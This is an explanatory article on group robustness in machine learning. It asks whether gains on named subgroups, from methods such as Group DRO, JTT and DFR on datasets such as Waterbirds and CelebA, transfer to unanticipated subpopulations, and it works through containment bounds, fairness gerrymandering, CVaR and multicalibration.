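# Whether robustness gains on named data subgroups transfer to unanticipated subpopulations

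## Named groups, unanticipated groups and what transfer means

Group robustness research studies how well a machine learning model performs on particular subgroups of its data, such as patients of one sex or birds in an unusual setting, as well as on the data as a whole. Developers usually list subgroups, measure the model's accuracy on each, and train it to do better on the worst. A *named group* is a subgroup they specify in advance and use in training, tuning or testing. An *unanticipated group* is one that nobody specified at any of those stages. It is an open question whether work on named groups raises, lowers or does not change the model's accuracy on unanticipated ones.

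Research on the subject relies heavily on an image set called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to label each image "waterbird" (a seabird such as a gull, or a waterfowl such as a mallard) or "landbird". In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, 95% of the landbirds appear against bamboo or broadleaf forest, and the rest have the opposite background. A mallard in front of bamboo is still a waterbird, so a model should ignore the background, but the background predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images.

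Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The formula doesn't distinguish features of the bird, such as the shape of its bill, from the water behind it. A model that relies on the background can lower the average loss quickly but then fail on a gull in a forest. The background is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to pick up or less noisy than the relevant features.

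To measure the damage, researchers split the data into four groups, one for each combination of label and suspected attribute, here the background. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracies below for a model with standard training.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
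| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The average accuracy is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among a stated set of groups, in this case 72.6%. The score depends on which groups are in the set. Half of each kind of bird in the test set appears on each background, so grouping the same predictions by label alone would raise the worst-group accuracy to about 84%. Longer lists of groups push the score down. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a family of image sets with adjustable numbers of classes and styles, includes a calculation in which the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, even if every group's accuracy is drawn at random from the same distribution. Benchmarks still use finite lists of groups. *ProME* (2026), a method for training without group labels, uses such lists both to choose its models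 and to score them.

### Four ways to train for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. It looks for

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss in g) ]

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the weight of the current example's group. This requires a group label on every training image. The method also needs a limit on how closely the model fits the training data, because a large network can reach almost zero loss on every training image, including those in the worst group, which leaves nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task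 is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. With ordinary settings, Group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, it reached 86.7%.

Resampling to equal group sizes is simpler. One version draws training images so that every group comes up equally often. Another discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest, a procedure that *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) sets out formally. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 out of 4,795. Both versions need group labels for training. Class rebalancing, a weaker method, gives each label equal weight and needs no group labels in training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that class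 rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on average over four benchmarks, while discarding images to equalise the groups raised it to 78.8%.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes only the last layer of a network, which combines the learned features into a decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observed that a standard model trained on Waterbirds does learn what the birds look like. Their model scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, and 93.7% after they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. DFR therefore keeps the standard model's features, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group.

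Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, trains two models. The first gets a short round of standard training. The second trains on the full set, with each image the first misclassified repeated many times (100 times for Waterbirds). The misclassified Waterbirds images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although the first model was trained without group labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues collected Waterbirds results for all of these methods. The figures come from several papers with different tuning, so a gap of two or three points between methods is little evidence that one is better.

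| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | No | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| JTT | No | For tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Resampling (discarding images) | Yes | For tuning | 89.1% | Not given |
| Group DRO | Yes | For tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| DFR | No | For fitting the last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% |

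Much of the gain depends on tuning, which means trying several settings, such as different lengths of training, and keeping the one that does best on held-out validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of their standard model. So JTT needs no group labels for training, but somebody still has to know that backgrounds are a problem and label a validation set accordingly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Waterbirds on land are therefore a named group for JTT, as they are for Group DRO, so a gain on them is not evidence of transfer.

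Tuning for the worst *class*, which requires only ordinary labels, may avoid this problem. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models and found that those tuned this way scored, on average, less than two points below those tuned on labelled groups.

### Groups that nobody listed

Unanticipated groups stand in different relations to the training data, and an answer for one sort need not hold for another.

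Some unanticipated subpopulations are present in the training data but have no label. Waterbirds contains seabirds and waterfowl, oceans and lakes, and bamboo and broadleaf forest, but the usual four groups don't separate them. When Group DRO raises the weight of "waterbird on land", it raises the weight of all 56 images in that group together, whatever their mix of species and forest. Hidden disease subtypes in medical images are a practical example.

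Other unanticipated groups are intersections of named attributes. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic, with labels for mentions of eight identities, including female, Black and Muslim. The standard score is the worst result across 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and verdict. A comment that mentions Black women counts towards both the "Black" and "female" scores, but no score covers only comments that mention both. The developer has the labels needed to check this group but has not combined them. Combining all of them is difficult, because eight yes-or-no attributes and two verdicts make 512 groups, many of which are likely to contain few comments or none. For their Group DRO model, Liu and colleagues instead merged the identities into a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of them.

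A third kind of group is absent from the training data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives the example of a pandemic, in which a model optimised for the patient groups of the early months could fail on groups that emerged later. Reweighting cannot help such a group directly, because there are no examples of it to reweight. The group can benefit only if training on the named groups moves the model towards features that also work for it.

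Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call attribute generalisation, and their results suggest it is harder. When they ran DFR with class labels instead of group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living17, an image set whose test subtypes do not occur in training, the corresponding score fell from 27.7% to 26.3%.

The categories can overlap. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) rebuilt Waterbirds so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. Training still included seabirds over water, so only the combination of seabird and land was missing.

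### The transfer effect

Let h be a group outside the named list. Train one model with the intervention (Group DRO, say) and another without it, keeping the data, the architecture and the tuning effort the same. The *transfer effect* on h is

T(h) = (accuracy on h with the intervention) − (accuracy on h without it)

Transfer is positive if T(h) is above zero and absent if T(h) is zero; if T(h) is below zero, the intervention has harmed the group. In practice, "absent" means that the difference is too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs. That variation can be large. Over five runs of Group DRO on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points in worst-group accuracy. Nobody can compute T for a group that nobody has thought of, so experimenters use a stand-in called a *withheld group*, which they know about but hide from the method.

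The comparison has to be with the same model, because results for standard training vary widely between papers. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of standard training is 60.0% under the default settings of Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 85.5% in those of Idrissi and colleagues. A researcher who took a baseline from another paper could find an apparent effect of 25 points that came from tuning alone. The baseline can also include part of the intervention. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for standard training, and without those labels its average over the four benchmarks dropped by 15.6 points.

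An invented example shows how little the named score settles. Suppose that a fifth of the test images of waterbirds on land show bamboo and the rest broadleaf forest, and that nobody has labelled the difference. Standard training gets 60% right on both. After Group DRO the named group stands at 86%. Any of the following would produce that figure:

| Broadleaf (80% of the group) | Bamboo (20% of the group) | Named group | Transfer effect on bamboo |
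|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 85% | 60% → 90% | 60% → 86% | +30 points |
| 60% → 92.5% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 86% | 0 |
| 60% → 95% | 60% → 50% | 60% → 86% | −10 points |

A developer with only the named score sees the same 26-point rise in every row. Bamboo images at least contribute to that score, but a group missing from the test set does not, so any change in performance on that group is consistent with the named result.

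Harm is also plausible. In the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The Group DRO model must have done worse on some kinds of image that the standard model handled well, and these two figures don't show which.

The transfer effect is the difference in accuracy between two training methods on the same group, and it is easy to confuse with a drop in one method's accuracy when the data change. Jo and colleagues trained Group DRO on a version of CelebA in which no blond men wore glasses, then tested it on a version in which all of them did. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, against 89.3% on the ordinary version of the data. On Waterbirds, with waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test, it was 91.7%, against 94.1% on the ordinary version after they had corrected the labels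 of three species. The drop on CelebA is alarming, but it doesn't measure transfer, because Jo and colleagues did not run standard training on the altered sets. Group DRO may have been more or less accurate on blond men with glasses than standard training would have been.

Sagawa and colleagues did make a comparison of the right form in a supplementary experiment on CelebA. They hid each person's sex from Group DRO and gave it five other attributes: wearing lipstick, which is related to sex, and four meant as distractions, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 named groups. They then scored the model on the four original groups, blond and dark-haired men and women. The lowest of the four accuracies was 78.9%, against 37.8% for standard training with the same strong penalty and 86.7% for Group DRO with the true attribute. The group that scored 37.8% under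 standard training therefore gained at least 41 points, although nobody had named it in training. This is a large positive transfer, but lipstick is a close proxy for sex, and a developer facing a truly unanticipated group has no reason to expect the named attributes to include so good a substitute.

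## What good results on named groups can and cannot guarantee

Every classifier that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on at least one group, the set of all examples it gets wrong. For this reason, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, conclude that protecting unknown groups is impossible in theory. A better training method doesn't solve this, because any remaining errors form another such group.

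The same construction works for the transfer effect. On CelebA, with a strong penalty on large parameters, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average test accuracy of 95.8% for standard training and 93.5% for Group DRO. Standard training must therefore have correctly classified at least 2.3% of the test images that Group DRO got wrong, as a share of the whole test set. On the group made up of those images, standard training scores 100% and Group DRO scores 0%, a transfer effect of −100 points. Any intervention that introduces a single new mistake harms some group in this sense.

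Few people would worry about such a group, because nobody can define it without first looking at the model's errors. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, liken a demand to protect it to overfitting. The groups that matter in practice, such as patients over 80 or waterbirds in bamboo, are defined independently of the model's errors and usually have some structure. Kearns and colleagues propose protecting large groups defined by a limited family of rules, because a big enough sample then gives reliable estimates for all of them at once. Multicalibration rests on a similar idea.

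Jain and colleagues instead assume that a group worth finding depends on different training examples from the rest of the data. They used this assumption to guess the groups, then removed the training images that did the most harm to the weaker ones. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.9% to 81.0% without any group labels. The impossibility argument therefore rules out a guarantee with no assumption about which groups count, but it leaves room for real gains on groups that nobody labelled.

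### Groups inside a named group

The simplest useful assumption is that the unanticipated group lies wholly inside a named one. Let the named group have error rate e, and let the unanticipated group h make up a share a of it. The named group's error is then a weighted average:

e = a · (error on h) + (1 − a) · (error on the rest)

The error on the rest cannot be below zero, so

error on h ≤ e / a

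The limit is reached when every mistake in the named group falls in h. For a named group with 5% error, the limit works out as follows.

| Share of the named group that h makes up | Highest possible error on h |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

Once h's share is no larger than the named group's error rate, the bound is empty.

Social scientists have used this arithmetic since the 1950s. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, credit it to Duncan and Davis, who proposed it in 1953 to infer individuals' behavior from area totals. The secret ballot hides how many black and white residents voted, but a precinct's overall turnout and racial makeup limit the possibilities. In one precinct that King and colleagues describe, 88% of the voting-age residents were black and turnout was 19%. Black turnout must have been between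 7% and 21%, but white turnout could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Similarly, a named group's score narrows the possible scores for a subgroup that makes up most of the group, but may not narrow them at all for a small one.

A low bound is also no evidence that h has benefited. Suppose a named group has 1,000 test images, 100 of which belong to a subgroup nobody has noticed.

| | Errors before | Errors after |
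|---|---|---|
| Named group (1,000 images) | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Unnoticed subgroup (100 images) | 0 (0%) | 50 (50%) |
| All other images (900) | 200 (22%) | 0 (0%) |

The named group's error has fallen by three quarters, while the subgroup's error has risen from 0% to 50%. The intervention also lowered the upper bound on the subgroup's error from 100% to 50%. The developer can therefore guarantee a lower maximum error for the subgroup than before, even though the model now performs much worse on it. No tighter bound can be derived from e and a alone, because the subgroup's error in this example equals the bound.

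A gain on the named group does force a gain on h if it is large enough. The images outside h make up a share 1 − a of the group, so they can account for at most that much of any fall in its error rate. If the error falls by more, by an amount Δ, the remainder must come from h, and the transfer effect on h is at least

(Δ − (1 − a)) / a

In the CelebA comparison with the strong penalty, the group that scored 37.8% under standard training scored at least 86.7% under Group DRO, a gain of at least 48.9 points. Any subgroup with three quarters of that group's test images must have gained at least 32 points. A subgroup with a quarter of them could have done worse under Group DRO than under standard training, although its error under Group DRO is at most 53%. Smaller improvements guarantee gains only for larger subgroups. The 15-point fall in the example above guarantees a gain only for subgroups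 that make up more than 85% of the named group.

The bound applies only to the data used to measure the error, and training data are a poor choice. With ordinary settings, a model trained with Group DRO classified every CelebA training image correctly, so the bound on training error was zero for every possible subgroup, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was 41.1%. Even when the error is measured on held-out data, the bound is reliable in use only to the extent that those data resemble the data the model will be used on.

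An unanticipated group may also spread over several named groups. The Group DRO objective offers some protection in this case because, as Sagawa and colleagues explain, the loss on the worst named group is an upper limit on the average loss for any mixture of the named groups. For example, a new hospital might have many more elderly patients than the old hospitals did. If its elderly and younger patients are typical of the two named groups, the model's average loss there cannot exceed its loss on the worse of the two. But if the new hospital's elderly patients mostly have a rare form of the disease, they are an atypical subgroup of the elderly, and only the much weaker containment bound applies.

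### Groups where named attributes cross

Intersections lie inside two or more named groups at once, so one might expect good results on those groups to protect them better. They need not. Imagine a diagnostic model tested on equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, with these error rates:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | 40% | 20% |
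| Men | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A developer who names women, men, younger patients and older patients as groups measures 20% error in each. However, the model is wrong for 40% of older women and never wrong for older men. Each combination of sex and age makes up half of a named group, so by the containment bound its error can be at most 40%. Older women and younger men both reach that limit.

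Kearns and colleagues named this pattern *fairness gerrymandering*. Their example concerns decisions instead of errors. In a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split, a classifier gives a positive decision to every black man and white woman, and to nobody else. Men, women, black people and white people all receive positive decisions half the time, but black women never receive one.

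An intervention can reduce error in every named group and still harm many of the people in those groups. If the diagnostic model had started with 25% error in every cell and ended with the errors in the table, error would have fallen by five points in all four named groups. But it would have risen by 15 points for older women and younger men. They make up half of all the patients, and each of them belongs to two of the named groups.

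More attributes make the bound weaker. The eight identities in CivilComments, for example, allow 256 combinations. If the examples were spread evenly over them, each combination within a group defined by a single attribute would make up 1/128 of that group, and the bound would allow the combination's error to be as high as 100% unless the group's error was below 0.8%.

Good results on single attributes limit the harm to intersections under some conditions, as Molina and Loiseau (2022) show in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. They compare two groups by the ratio of the rates at which the groups receive the same prediction. If the attributes are independent of one another, both in the population and among people who receive the same prediction, the worst ratio between two intersections is at most the product of the worst ratios for the single attributes.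 For example, if the worst ratio is 1.2 for sex and 1.2 for race, no intersection of the two receives a prediction at more than 1.44 times the rate of another.

The gerrymandering example shows why independence in the population is not enough. Race and sex are independent there, but every man who receives a positive decision is black and every woman who does is white. The ratio is 1 for each attribute alone and infinite between black men and black women. Molina and Loiseau say that real data "almost never" meet their two conditions by chance. They also prove bounds that hold without independence, but these leave out a chosen fraction of cases and become looser as the attributes become more dependent.

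*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) examined how often gerrymandering happens in practice. It was a follow-up by the four researchers who had named the problem. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets about people or communities, equalising false-positive rates (how often the model wrongly predicts "yes") across groups defined by one attribute at a time. They then searched for subgroups, defined by weighted combinations of the attributes, whose false-positive rate was far from the overall rate. They scored each subgroup by multiplying that gap by the subgroup's size.

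| Dataset | What the model predicts | Effect of equalising single attributes on the worst subgroup found |
|---|---|---|
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | About as good as targeting subgroups directly |
| Communities and Crime | High violent crime in a community | Some improvement, but much less than targeting subgroups |
| Adult | Income of at least $50,000 | Some improvement, but much less than targeting subgroups |
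| Student | Course performance | No consistent relationship |

Improvements on the named attributes carried over to combinations of them in three of the four datasets, but almost fully in only one. The number of protected attributes doesn't explain the difference. Law School has four and Adult has three, yet their results differ widely. The evidence is modest, since Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training data, and the Student set has only 396 people. It also concerns gaps between groups, which can shrink without anybody's predictions becoming more accurate.

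### When Group DRO leaves out a group

The examples so far show that harm to an unnamed group is possible. A theorem in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Proposition 3.3, goes further and identifies a situation in which something of the kind must occur. It divides a population into two or more groups that don't overlap, all of them present in training. The *risk* of a model on a group is its expected loss there, and standard training is assumed to find the model with the lowest risk over the whole population. Now run Group DRO on a list that omits one group. According to the proposition, there is always at least one group whose omission leads to one of these results:

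- the standard model is already an optimal solution for the groups still on the list, so Group DRO cannot improve on its worst-group risk;
- at least one optimal Group DRO model has a higher risk on the omitted group than the standard model has.

The proof depends on a short lemma: any model whose group risks differ from those of the standard model is worse for at least one group. Write π_g for group g's share of the population and R_g for a model's risk on that group. The population risk is the weighted sum

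R = Σ π_g · R_g

The standard model has the lowest possible weighted sum of group risks. If another model with different group risks were no worse on any group, it would be better on at least one, and its weighted sum would be lower because every share π_g is above zero. This is impossible, so the other model must be worse on at least one group.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) states the familiar optimisation result that any model minimising a weighted sum of group losses is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other model can do better for one group without doing worse for another. This result is not specific to Group DRO, and it doesn't identify the group that loses, which could well be a named group.

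The proof chooses which group to omit so that the lemma's result about "some group" applies to the omitted group. Suppose that Group DRO with a complete list of groups finds a model that differs from the standard one. By the lemma, some group is worse off under this model than under standard training, and the proof omits that group. There are then two cases, depending on whether the worst risk on the remaining groups can now go lower.

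If training on the shorter list can lower the worst risk among the remaining groups, the new model must do at least as badly on the omitted group as the complete-list model did. Otherwise, its worst-group risk over all the groups would be lower than the complete-list model's, which was already the lowest possible. If the worst risk can't go lower, the complete-list model is still one of the optimal solutions for the shorter list, and it already did worse on the omitted group than standard training. When the complete-list and standard models have the same group risks, the proof instead omits the group with the lowest risk, and a similar argument applies.

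The result is weaker than it first appears, and a small example makes the reason visible. Suppose that there are only two possible models for a bird task, one that relies on the background and one that relies on the bird. These are their error rates:

| Group | Share of population | Background model | Bird model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on their usual background | 80% | 2% | 12% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10% | 40% | 12% |
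| Landbirds on water | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Whole population | 100% | 9.6% | 12% |

Standard training selects the background model, with 9.6% error overall. Group DRO with all three groups selects the bird model, whose worst group has 12% error instead of 40%. If the developer forgets landbirds on water, Group DRO still selects the bird model because of the waterbirds on land, and the forgotten group's error drops from 40% to 12%. The same happens if the developer forgets waterbirds on land. The proposition holds only because of the birds on their usual background, whose error rises from 2% to 12% when the developer forgets them.

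Two of the three possible omissions therefore produce a transfer effect of +28 points, which is consistent with the theorem. The omission doesn't cause the harm in the third case, since Group DRO with the complete list raises the error on usual-background birds by exactly as much. The proof relies on a group that does well under standard training and gets worse when results on other groups improve. In practice this group is often the majority, which a developer is unlikely to overlook. The proposition doesn't establish whether a small group that standard training already serves badly would be harmed or helped.

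The paper describes the proposition as an existence result. It includes a simulation in which accuracy falls for a small omitted group, but the simulation is designed so that the named and omitted groups need opposite cues.

### Real networks are not exact optima

The lemma also assumes that the standard model exactly minimises the population risk. A trained network instead minimises loss on a finite sample, often with a penalty or early stopping, and nothing ensures that it finds the best model for new data. Test accuracies from Sagawa and colleagues show how much this can matter. Each cell gives standard training first and Group DRO second.

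| Dataset and settings | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 97.3% → 97.4% | 60.0% → 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% → 96.6% | 21.3% → 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% → 93.2% | 6.7% → 86.0% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 94.8% → 94.7% | 41.1% → 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% → 93.5% | 37.8% → 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% → 91.8% | 25.0% → 88.3% |

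With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO was more accurate than the standard model both on average and on the worst group. The standard model was therefore not the most accurate available, so the lemma gives no reason to think that any group had to lose accuracy, though one may have. The lemma is also about loss, which accuracy reflects only roughly. The CelebA results look more like the trade-off in the theorem, because average accuracy fell by two to three points wherever Group DRO helped the worst group.

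The networks trained with ordinary settings fitted practically all of their training images under either method, so neither objective required a trade-off between groups. Yet the two Waterbirds models differed by almost 17 points on the worst group of the test set. That difference comes from how each network generalises to new images, which the proposition does not address.

A model short of the optimum has room to improve, but an intervention can also move it further away and make every group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that many fairness methods do this to image classifiers. In one experiment on CelebA, they penalised the difference between men and women in the true-positive rate, the share of real positives that the model detects. Stronger penalties narrowed the difference, but accuracy fell for both sexes, including the one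 that started with lower accuracy. The difference can shrink even as accuracy falls, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer has a difference of zero.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to the same near-perfect fit, which leaves a penalty computed on the training images with nothing useful to correct, although the penalty can still disturb training. Fairness penalties can also cause problems in simple models. When Tanji and colleagues added one to logistic regression on employment data, the resulting models were worse than necessary, since other settings would have lowered the loss for one sex without raising it for the other.

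Of the methods Zietlow and colleagues tested, only their own improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. Their method uses held-out data to find the group with the lowest accuracy, then generates extra synthetic training images for that group to help the network generalise better on it.

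## Guarantees for groups defined by a rule instead of a list

A developer who cannot list every group that matters can instead set a rule for which groups count. The rule might include every subpopulation above a certain size, or every group that a short combination of recorded attributes can pick out. Kearns and colleagues took this approach when they proposed protecting large groups that belong to a limited family. A theorem about the whole family covers every group in it, including those nobody has thought of. Its usefulness depends on how strong the guarantee is for each group and on whether the unanticipated group belongs to the family.

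### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

The broadest family in common use contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share a of the population. Training for the worst of them means finding

min over θ of [ max over subpopulations of share a or more (average loss in the subpopulation) ]

This is the Group DRO objective with a size limit in place of the list. For a given model, the worst subpopulation is the fraction a of examples with the highest loss. Its average loss is the model's *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Take ten examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6, and let a be 20%. The average loss is 0.44, but the CVaR is 1.4, the average of the two highest. An equivalent formula is easier to minimise during training:

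CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/a) · average of max(loss − η, 0) ]

Examples with losses below the cutoff η add nothing to the average. In the example, η = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 5 × 0.18 = 1.4.

If a model's CVaR for a = 10% is 0.5, then no group with at least a tenth of the population has an average loss above 0.5, whoever its members are. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used a related form of worst-case training to protect minorities that the developer cannot identify. It addressed a feedback loop in which, for example, a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away, leaving fewer of them in the next round of training data. It showed that standard training can widen performance gaps between groups over time, even when the first model is fair. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via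 Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) developed a general framework of this kind for hidden subpopulations and other changes in the data.

The guarantee weakens badly when the loss simply counts mistakes (0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Suppose a model has error rate e. By the containment bound, with the whole population as the named group, no subpopulation of share a can have an error above

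min(1, e/a)

The worst subpopulation always reaches this limit, because the family includes the subpopulation with the most mistakes. The only property of the model that affects the limit is its average error e. Among models with e below a, lower average error means lower worst-subpopulation error, and models with e at or above a all tie at 100%. The objective therefore ranks classifiers almost exactly as average error does.

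For example, of the two invented bird models from the previous section, the one that relies on the background has 9.6% error overall and 40% on its worst named group, while the one that relies on the bird has 12% error on every group.

| Minimum share a | Worst error, background model | Worst error, bird model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.2% | 24% |
| 20% | 48% | 60% |
| 10% | 96% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |

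The background model does as well or better in every row. In practice, networks train on smoother losses, which also depend on how confident a wrong prediction is, so CVaR training can still produce a different model from standard training. But for reducing mistakes in the worst group, the CVaR objective offers almost no benefit over optimizing the average.

### Groups defined by inputs or by unmeasured variables

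The family is too broad because it includes groups defined by the outcome. For example, 100 of 1,000 patients with identical medical records might later fall ill. No model could have identified those 100 in advance, but they form a subpopulation on which the prediction "healthy" is always wrong.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, admit only subpopulations defined by the model's inputs. A group may then contain more or fewer of these patients, but it must take the sick and the healthy in the same proportions, so the error among them stays at 10%. In the CVaR formula, the loss on each example gives way to the expected loss for its input:

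min over η of [ η + (1/a) · average of max(expected loss given x − η, 0) ]

Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, point out that when groups are defined only by inputs, the best possible classifier for the whole population is also the best possible one for every group. Average and worst-case performance therefore need not conflict.

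However, the expected loss is hard to estimate because most inputs occur only once in a dataset, with one label. Substituting the observed loss brings back the original objective. The usual remedy is to assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses and look for neighbourhoods where the model does badly. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. At that rate, halving the error with ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data.

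The smoothness assumption matters even more for images. A clear photograph of a gull leaves no doubt about its label, so the expected loss for that photograph equals the observed loss. Defining groups by inputs alone then rules out no groups, and only the smoothness assumption about neighbouring images prevents the worst group from being the set of all mistakes.

A rule based on the inputs also cannot use a variable that nobody recorded. Srivastava and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict heart disease from obesity in the general population. It may fail in a drug rehabilitation centre with many former smokers, because smokers are often underweight but still have a high risk of heart disease. The relation between obesity and heart disease might be the same in both populations once smoking is taken into account.

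Their solution, UV-DRO, defines groups by the inputs x and an unmeasured variable c. Crowdworkers write additional reasons why each training example's features might lead to its label. These free-text answers stand in for c during training, when the method minimises the loss on the worst subpopulation defined by x and c. The finished model uses only x, so nobody has to annotate new cases. Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% on recognising rotated digits and 1.5–5% on an analysis of New York police stops where location was the confounder.

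The method extends protection to groups that the dataset does not identify, but it requires the link between x, c and the label to be the same in training and in use. The annotations must also track the true variable closely. The method relies on a list of reasons supplied by annotators, which is much looser than a list of groups. If no annotator thinks of smoking, nothing in the method specifically protects smokers.

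A less demanding approach is to form the groups with an algorithm. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, clustered training examples by a pretrained model's internal representation of them, then ran Group DRO on the clusters. On five benchmarks, this gave substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than the unadapted model, although neither training nor tuning used the true groups. But the objective covers only mixtures of the clusters, so it guarantees nothing for a small group scattered across several of them.

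### Auditing and correcting predictions

Another family contains every group that a simple function of the inputs can pick out, such as "women over 65 who have diabetes and live alone". If a hospital records 100 yes-or-no attributes, choosing four and fixing a yes or no for each defines about 63 million groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed how to make a model's predicted probabilities right on average in all sufficiently large groups of such a family at once.

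Let f(x) be the predicted probability of an outcome, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if not. A predictor satisfies *multiaccuracy* with tolerance α if, for every group S in the family,

| average of (y − f(x)) over S | ≤ α

*Multicalibration* is stricter. It also separates the members of S by the prediction they receive, and requires that for every value v,

| average of (y − v) over members of S with f(x) = v | ≤ α

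The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some values of v apply to very few people.

Multicalibration, the stricter condition, rules out arbitrary treatment that multiaccuracy allows. If everyone in a group has a 50% risk, a model could assign 0% to half of them and 100% to the other half and still satisfy multiaccuracy on that group. Calibration on one large group isn't enough either. If a lender predicts a poor community's average repayment rate for every member, the predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for the members most likely to repay. If a rule in the family identifies those members, multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated for them too.

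The training method repeats two steps. An audit searches the family for a group whose average prediction is too far from its average outcome, and a correction then shifts the predictions for that group by the size of the gap. The procedure ends when no audit finds a large enough gap. Take a population divided equally into four cells with these true risks:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
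| Women | 10% | 50% |
| Men | 50% | 10% |

A model that predicts 30% for every patient is right on average for women, men, younger patients and older patients. An audit of those four groups therefore finds no gap, which is another example of fairness gerrymandering. If the family of groups also includes the four combinations of sex and age, the audit finds a gap of 20 percentage points in each combination, and four corrections remove these gaps.

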